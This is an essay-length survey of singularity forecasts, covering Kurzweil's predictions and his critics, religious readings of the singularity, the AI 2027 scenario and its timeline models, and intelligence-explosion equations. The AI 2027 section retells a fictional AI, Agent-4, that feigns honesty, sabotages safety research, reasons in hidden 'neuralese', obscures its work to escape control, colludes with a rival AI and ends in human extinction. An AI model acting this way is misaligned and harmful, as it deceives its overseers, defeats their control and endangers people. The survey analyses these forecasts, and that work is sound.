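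The shortfall matters because Kurzweil derived his 2045 date from hardware. He calculated that in 2045 $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of ten billion brains, and that the computers produced in a single year would have a billion times the power of all human brains in 2005. For $1,000 to buy that much, price-performance would have to double about every six or seven months for twenty years, starting from the 2025 card. If it doubled once a year, it would rise only a millionfold, and $1,000 would buy at most about 2 × 10²¹ calculations per second.

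The 2029 prediction may not require better hardware, but the prediction's wording matters a great deal. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when the model was instructed to play a certain kind of person. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 on a harder test. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Kapor wins if no computer passes for human before 2030. Under the published rules, each of three judges questions each candidate for two hours.

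*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much stronger version of Kurzweil's prediction, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". AI systems now write long programs and prove new theorems, so the date looks far less strange than it did in 2005. But "everything" includes nursing and plumbing, where machines are much further behind, so Kurzweil could win his bet and still be wrong about this stronger prediction.

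The 2045 prediction is even harder to score. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then, but in a 2024 interview he said a millionfold. No one could measure which figure was right, because intelligence has no unit in which a thousandfold difference makes sense.

Even modest predictions can be hard to judge. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years, through drugs that change how fat cells store fat. The weight-loss drug Wegovy reached the American market in 2021, several years after Kurzweil's deadline and decades before Watson's. However, it works largely by reducing appetite, so it is not quite the drug either man described.

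IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examines his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. He was wrong if he meant it literally, and if he meant only that devices would become smaller and more common, he was right about something many people expected. The article argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". That is a fair description of his looser claims, but less so of his hardware figures, which were specific enough to be tested and turned out to be wrong.

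### S-curves and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil plots major events on a chart to show that change has been accelerating since life began. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years pass between the origin of life and complex cells, but only fourteen years pass between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

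A chart of this kind will show something like a straight line even if change is not accelerating. If a historian lists one event from a year ago, one from ten years ago, one from a hundred and one from a thousand, the gaps are 9, 90 and 900 years, and they lie on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the events were. People remember the recent past in more detail, so they tend to make lists in which the gaps shrink toward the present. An event from a thousand years ago also cannot have a gap of more than a thousand years after it, because the next event on the list is in the past too.

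Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choices, since fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan show the same trend. This rules out a personal bias but not one shared by all the compilers, who were looking back from roughly the same date.

One of the compilers, the physicist Theodore Modis, had merged thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil printed the result as support for his law, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis accused singularity writers of failing to define their terms, check their data and estimate their uncertainties.

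Modis's main objection is that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. If a quantity has a ceiling of 100, its S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential while the quantity is small. By the time it reaches 13, the exponential would have reached about 15, so an observer could begin to notice the difference. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argued that Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which growth starts to look explosive, cannot come later than about this point. A quantity at 13 percent of its ceiling can grow only about eightfold, so Modis allowed one more order of magnitude of growth after the knee in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

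An exponential curve has no knee. Redrawing the graph with a taller scale moves the apparent bend to a different year. Kurzweil therefore has no good reason to say that humanity has just reached the knee, and Modis cannot use it to locate the ceiling. For computing, the physical ceiling is very far off. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter is more than thirty powers of ten above the speed of a present-day graphics card. A lack of money, electricity or new ideas may stop progress long before that, but nobody can predict when from the shape of an S-curve.

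Modis also made testable predictions. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wrote that an exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 as important as the earlier ones in cosmic history, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But it still takes judgement to decide whether an event ranks with the origin of life. A historian in 2100 might well put a milestone in the 2010s, when engineers learned to train large neural networks. Modis's refutation is therefore weakened, as Kurzweil's line is, by its dependence on which events are selected as milestones.

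### The complexity of the brain

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed a different part of the case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get it: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

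Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them contrasting a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular task. Copying a system's structure does not avoid the problem. For example, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram does not show how the parts work together.

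Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book and cited only an essay from 2001. The economist Robin Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* that Kurzweil did not defend copying a brain blindly, and quoted him as saying that engineers need to understand how each type of neuron works. By contrast, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, held that good enough scans would let people simulate a brain they did not understand.

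Kurzweil's more interesting reply is that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suppose. A year earlier, in a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers described in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he had estimated that the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. Listing the brain's hundred trillion connections, with the address of the neuron at the other end of each, would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so the genome cannot specify every connection separately. It must contain rules for making patterns that the growing brain repeats many times and then adjusts through experience.

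This refutes the idea that evolution has designed each circuit individually. It does not show that anyone will understand the brain soon, because a short set of rules can produce very complicated behaviour. Conway's Game of Life needs only a few lines of rules to switch squares on a grid on and off according to their neighbours, yet patterns on the grid can carry out any computation. Progress in brain science since 2011 has been closer to what Allen and Greaves expected. Researchers published the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and still cannot predict all of the worm's behaviour from it. In 2024 they completed the diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

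AI made rapid progress anyway. Engineers took the third route and trained large neural networks on text, images and other data, without waiting for a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves had thought this route unpromising, and Kurzweil had expected brain science to guide the work. So the complexity brake has done little to delay the machines, though its effect on them was Allen and Greaves's main concern.

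But the brake could still prevent the merger. An implant that extends memory or reasoning has to exchange signals with living neurons in a form they can use, so its designers must know how the brain represents thoughts. The first implant that the company Neuralink put in a person, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. It lets a paralysed user move a cursor by thinking, which is useful but far from increasing someone's intelligence. If machines keep advancing faster than brain science, people in 2045 may live alongside superintelligent machines they cannot merge with.

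### Is it a religion?

Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* repeats the nickname "rapture of the geeks" for the singularity, after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Modis wrote that he had kept his distance from what he called a cult. Critics can also point to Kurzweil's own religious language. When a documentary film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He describes reverence for human creativity as the religion of his childhood, and recalls that his grandfather, after handling original manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci, spoke "as if he had touched the work of God himself".

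Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the same pattern in the books of Moravec, Kurzweil and like-minded authors as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses:

- **A flawed world.** The authors of the apocalypses felt trapped in a world under evil or foreign rule. Kurzweil feels trapped in a body that he calls frail and a brain that he calls extremely slow.
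- **Transcendence.** A radically better world will soon replace this one. In an apocalypse God guarantees its arrival, and in Kurzweil's account evolution does.
- **New bodies.** The saved receive purified bodies suited to the new world, as Saint Paul promised the Corinthians. Kurzweil promises nanobots, virtual bodies and a "Human Body Version 3.0".

Geraci also argued that the promises benefit the people who make them by bringing robotics and AI research public attention, prestige and money. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, went further and called the singularity a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of last things without a god, which hides the interests of technology companies. He asked who would be allowed to become immortal and found that futurists had not addressed the question.

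Davis also compared them with Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster who predicted that the world would end in May 2011 and, when nothing happened, moved the date to October. The comparison fits the many AI researchers whose deadlines have passed, but not Kurzweil, who has kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045 for some twenty years.

The anthropologist Beth Singler's work suggests that religious ideas about AI do not all come from a few futurists promoting a message. Singler (2018) studied Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from an internet forum in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew that it might exist and did not help to build it. She compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake. Many people who discussed the Basilisk considered themselves thoroughly secular. In *"Blessed by the Algorithm"*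 (2020), Singler examined posts by Twitter users who used that phrase when a platform's software had brought them good luck. Some were joking, but they still used the language of a higher power.

But a claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The resemblance, though real, had no bearing on whether the universe had a beginning. Astronomers accepted the theory after detecting radiation left over from the hot early universe. Whether a machine can pass Kapor's test in 2029 will likewise depend on the machine's abilities.

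The comparison is also selective. Ancient apocalypses usually include a judgement that separates the righteous from the wicked, but Kurzweil's future has none. He also offers readers charts that they can check for mistakes, as Modis did, rather than asking for their faith or obedience.

The religious reading can explain why this story, among many possible ones about computers, attracts so much devotion, and why it so often has a single turning point that comes soon and ends death. It may also lead critics to explain too much. They often suspect that futurists place the singularity just within their own lifetimes so that it can save them, and Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) by comparing the dates in a large collection of AI predictions with the predictors' ages, and found no such pattern.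 Many predictors, young and old, chose a date fifteen to twenty-five years ahead.

The suspicion of wishful thinking has more force for some of Kurzweil's claims than for others. His hardware figures can be checked by measurement, whatever his motives. But he offers no data for his expectation that future superhuman minds will have great respect for their biological heritage and look after people who choose to remain as they are. In the book, he has George, an invented character who is a machine from 2048, confirm it.

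## A story built on a forecast: AI 2027

Kurzweil placed conversations among invented characters between his charts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) joins fiction and forecasting more closely, in a month-by-month story of a takeoff that takes many of its dates and quantities from forecasting models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel to a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the 2021 scenario he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports, though he also got many things wrong. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the sequel with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned their material into a readable story.

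The team wrote one period at a time, scrapped the first complete version and started again. It also ran about 25 exercises in which players acted out the events, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but its median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He thought it worth working out specific possibilities even if each was unlikely, though a vague forecast is more likely to come true.

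### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The story's leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, builds AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes its work on algorithms go 50 percent faster. In January 2027 Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the pace. A month later Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, by copying fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. China's best company, DeepCent, remains a few months behind.

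Agent-3 arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By June most of the company's staff have nothing useful to contribute. The best researchers work in shifts to keep up, because they know these are the last months in which their labour matters. Agent-4 arrives in September. Any one copy is better at AI research than any human, and each of the 300,000 copies does a year's worth of human thinking every week.

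Agent-4 is no more docile than Golem, but it hides this, whereas Golem told the generals. OpenBrain's training rewards success at hard tasks but rewards real honesty only where somebody can check the answer, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats its rules much as a chief executive treats regulations. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

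Agent-3 notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when it adds random noise to them, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Inspection tools also suggest that copies are thinking about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to. An employee leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a joint company and government committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

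### Neuralese

OpenBrain has trouble checking on Agent-3 and Agent-4 partly because they no longer reason in words. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, thousands of numbers pass through the layers of the network, but only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). Any chain of reasoning with more steps than the network has layers must pass through these tokens, so the model writes out its intermediate steps in text that people can read.

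In March 2027, OpenBrain starts feeding the model's internal numbers directly back to its early layers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the resulting code "neuralese" and says it may carry more than a thousand times as much information per step. The researchers must now ask the model to translate its thoughts or try to interpret the numbers with weak tools. Agent-4's neuralese later becomes as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans, a short version of Lem's ladder.

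Researchers at Meta published an experiment with this idea in 2024. As far as Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew, no leading company used it in its best models, and they guessed that this was because it makes training less efficient. When a model trains on an existing sentence, it can practise predicting every word at once, because all the words are already there. With neuralese, it must finish each step before it can start the next. Kokotajlo's team expected the benefits to outweigh this drawback by April 2027. Much of the plot depends on this uncertain engineering choice. The team added that the first AIs to automate research may still think in mostly honest English, which would make hidden motives much easier to find and the story considerably more hopeful.

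Neuralese would hide the thoughts of a mediocre mind equally well. Agent-3 also produces more than people can check, since they need several days to verify one day of its work. When overseers ask Agent-4 about its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations, so that nobody can use its discoveries to control it. People who cannot tell a hard explanation from a deliberately bad one may believe that a machine has passed beyond human understanding when it has not.

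### The two endings

In the first ending, the race, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as a very long but readable program. The result is Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over politicians and generals with excellent advice and small favours, not hypnotic powers of persuasion, and lets them depend on it. By the end of 2028 its factories produce a million robots a month. It has also made a secret pact with DeepCent-2, its Chinese rival, against the humans on both sides.

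The two governments sign a peace treaty and let a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replace their own systems. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. By 2035 laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and rings of satellites built from planetary material circle the sun. Creatures bred from humans, as corgis were bred from wolves, sit in office-like rooms and approve of everything they see, because their approval still satisfies one of the drives Agent-4 acquired in training.

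This resembles Moravec's conversion of matter more than the departures of Golem and Samantha. But Moravec's people could trade for a place in the new world, while the human minds here remain only as records that nobody runs, which would be hard to call survival even on Parfit's view.

AI 2027 includes a second ending, the slowdown, to show a more hopeful course from the same starting point. The committee restricts Agent-4, whose copies lose their shared memory and have to communicate in English. Investigators soon catch it lying and shut it down. OpenBrain then trains a new series of models that reason in readable text, and in 2028 the fourth, Safer-4, is superintelligent and obedient. America and China reach a treaty, although DeepCent-2 betrays its government as part of the bargain. Disease and poverty largely disappear, and people begin to settle the solar system.

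Safer-4 meets Good's condition, but it is docile towards a handful of people. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast on the team's later work, sum up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The team recommended neither. In July 2026 it published its preferred course, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

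### Forecast and invention

The story moves from measured trends to invention in stages.

| Step in the story | Date | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 200 times the computation of GPT-4 | late 2025 | Trends in chips and spending |
| Work on algorithms goes 50 percent faster | early 2026 | The authors' estimate |
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | An analysis of how such a theft could work; the date is invented |
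| Neuralese | March 2027 | A published experiment and a guess about costs |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | The timelines model |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | The takeoff model |
| Agent-4's hidden goals | September 2027 | One hypothesis chosen from several |
| The leak, the vote and the endings | from October 2027 | Invention, informed by the exercises |

"AI 2027" extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 onwards, the forecast depends mostly on AI's own contribution to AI research, and the paper says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The endings also use some calculation. For example, the paper estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory takes less than a year to produce its own weight in cars.

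#### When will an AI replace the best programmers?

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods to estimate when one will arrive.

The first method extends a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks and finds the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, which it calls the time horizon. This length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and about every four months after that. In early 2025 the best AI had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take thirteen more doublings. At four months each, that would take 52 months, until mid-2029. For an AI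 to do such tasks by March 2027, as in the story, the doublings would have to speed up.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR uses to compare AIs with human experts. The forecasters estimated when AIs would reach the top scores, then added time for each difference between the test and a real job, such as working in a very large code base.

This second method gave extremely uncertain results. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives Lifland's median as 2028, with an 80 percent range from 2025 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, got 2027, and FutureSearch got 2032. Allowing for events outside the model, such as a war over Taiwan, moved the three medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. The story's date of March 2027 falls early in these ranges.

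#### How fast does research go after that?

The takeoff model covers four milestones:

- In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder.
- In August it has a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of the research, including the choice of what to study.
- In November it has a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at research than the best human.
- In December it has a superintelligence.

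For each step, the forecasters estimated how long humans would need to complete it by improving software alone, then how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people 20 years and AI makes the work 50 times faster, it takes about five months.

AI 2027 calls this speed-up the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers cannot speed up so easily, so when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is only about five times as fast. Agent-3's vast workforce of programmers raises the multiplier only to 4 because most ideas still have to be tested on a limited number of chips.

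A high multiplier does not make progress endless either. If human researchers would run out of possible improvements after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limit in 18 to 37 days.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the most thorough criticism of the timelines model. titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist, examined the code in detail and objected mainly to the accelerating version of METR's trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The forecasters had argued that somebody who can manage a year-long project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier.

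If the first doubling takes four months, the thirteen doublings to a working year take about 30 months, and the infinitely many doublings after that take only ten more. If the best AI of early 2025 had been able to handle only one-second tasks, about a thousand times shorter than the tasks it could actually handle, the curve would have reached a working year only seven months later than it does now. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measured starting point.

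Other objections concerned the forecasters' second method and a graph they had posted on Twitter. In the second method, they fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores but had to guess its ceiling. The graph did not show a typical run of their model.

Lifland and his colleagues conceded the point about the graph and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out, but argued that guessing the ceiling was better than making no fit. Lifland had already released an improved model in June 2025, while titotal was finishing the article, and by July the team's updates had moved the median a year and a half later.

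*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal is too strict in expecting every calculation to match past data very closely, and that the critique goes too far in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the criticism but defends using such models. Using them is reasonable for someone who must make plans and has nothing better. titotal was more worried about people who had based major life decisions on the model, and those people had relied on the part with the least support.

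*Comments on AI 2027* raises a more general objection to the second method, which is that whenever AIs have closed the known gaps between a test and a job, people have discovered new ones. A reply on the same page points out that with earlier tests it was usually clearer from the start that a high score would not be enough.

### Later and earlier again

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to help less before that point. It also adopted a new milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder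 had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to track uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and to extrapolate growth in the amount above 1, so that a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 counts as one doubling.

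The largest change came in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the story. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

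Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the team's own model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November a probability below 4 percent. The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure and got a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Because the model had just missed so badly, it is a doubtful guide to the following year. The simpler extrapolations in the same update, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, probably deserve more weight.

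METR's figure also comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, broadly accepted the findings but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent.

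Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data released by OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. Naam argued that test tasks are tidier than real work because a computer must be able to mark them. Both findings can be true, since a company may speed up greatly by giving AIs many short tasks, but the story depends on AIs that can handle long tasks too.

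### Scoring the story

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If the whole timeline stretched in proportion, the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2028 and superintelligence in mid-2029. In July the team raised its estimate to about 75 percent, which would move those dates to November 2027 and November 2028. In August it gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

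The average combines quite different results. Revenue exceeded the prediction, while uplift scored very low, mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed they were faster. The team concluded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the original early-2025 figure, so the score showed almost no progress. The team has said it wishes it had better estimates of uplift.

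These scores do not contradict the November claim that reality was five months ahead. The grading averaged many measures over 2025, whereas the November comparison used one measure for one company in late 2026. That measure matters most to the plot because the takeoff depends on it, but it is also among the hardest to estimate.

Grading the forecast can show whether chips, spending, revenue and test scores are following the predicted path, and by the end of 2027 it will show whether the four milestones arrived on time. It cannot test the two endings in the same way, because they share the same history up to October 2027, and a perfect record until then would support both equally. The endings diverge at a committee vote, to which AI 2027 assigns no probability, and what follows depends on Agent-4's goals. Revenue and coding speed reveal little about those goals, because they would look much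 the same if Agent-4 were loyal.

AI 2027 compares writing these chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. People could still predict the winner, as they could with Deep Blue, but only because the two players are opponents. Whether advanced AIs would be our opponents is a separate question. Experiments can help answer it, for example by testing whether trained systems hide their aims from the people who check them. The prediction about neuralese, dated April 2027, is easier to check.

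## An intelligence explosion as a mathematical model

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois announced in the journal *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted this formula to estimates of population over two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people alive and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the number in brackets approaches zero and N rises without limit. A curve of this shape is a hyperbola, and growth that follows one is called hyperbolic.

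The formula had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way, so the choice of von Foerster's birthday as the exact day was presumably partly a joke. But the argument behind the curve was serious. Animals that compete for the same food multiply more slowly as they become more numerous. People can cooperate, so the three authors expected a larger population to cope better with nature and grow even faster. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

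| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the formula predicted population fairly well, if slightly low, but then it failed completely. Actual growth had peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and fell to about 1 percent by 2020, when the formula predicted 14 percent. People had become richer and better at producing food, but they were having fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. The curve would have failed eventually anyway, because a pregnancy takes nine months and a child needs well over a decade to become a parent, however many people there are.

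AI might not have this problem. A company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the new copies can start work immediately. If the copies are good at research, the loop that von Foerster saw in human history could start again in software.

### Doublings that get shorter

Good argued in words that machines would design better machines, which does not tell us how fast they would improve. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many recent models share:

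dA/dt = kAʳ

A is some measure of an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes the strength of the feedback. When ability doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2ʳ, so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Infinity |
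|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long | about 1,000 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | 3.9 years | after 4.2 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

If r is below 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In von Foerster's curve, r is about 2. Ord notes that the economist Michael Kremer found much the same pattern in population data going back a million years.

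Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real AI system would become infinitely capable. Modellers usually expect the equation to stop working before the date when it reaches infinity. It could still be useful if it fits for ten or twenty doublings, much as an exponential curve can describe the early spread of a disease that will eventually run out of people to infect.

### Where the exponent comes from

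The value of r has to come from somewhere. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it from an equation that economists use for research in general. The paper has 22 authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is now the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ says how much faster progress becomes when there are more researchers. The exponent β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down as the easy ideas run out.

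The authors then assume that AI does all the research. Better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

which has the same form as Ord's equation. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort and also write it as r, which can be confusing. Their ratio and Ord's exponent are different numbers, but they always pass 1 together.

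The paper sets λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. If software doubles in quality, the doubled workforce speeds up research by a factor of 2.64, but harder ideas slow it by a factor of 2.01. Overall, progress speeds up by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

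The AI workforce would be very large from the start. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of tests AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million such tasks a day, or the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that AI companies employ now. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present systems do.

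The estimates of λ and β are much less certain than the algebra. The central estimates of the ratio for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals for two areas include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers on a subject. Their data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress they credit to ideas may have come from more chips.

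The value of λ is strange too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the exponent would fall from 1.39 to 1.28, which would still produce an explosion, but a slower one.

### A date for infinity

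Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the same figures to work out when the equation reaches infinity. The time needed is

T = 1 / (εg)

where ε is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, and g is the growth rate at the start. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate of ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 per month. With ε at 0.39, T is 1 / (0.39 × 0.154), which is 16.65 months.

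This time to infinity is almost the same as Chan and colleagues' 17 months, but their figure is the time to a tenfold speed-up. The difference comes from how each paper uses the 4.5 months. Li's group treats it as the doubling time if growth stayed at its starting rate. Because growth accelerates immediately, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, in which case the model reaches infinity after 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up.

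Li and colleagues write that their figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 16.65-month period starts only when AI does all the research, and no company has reported reaching that point.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

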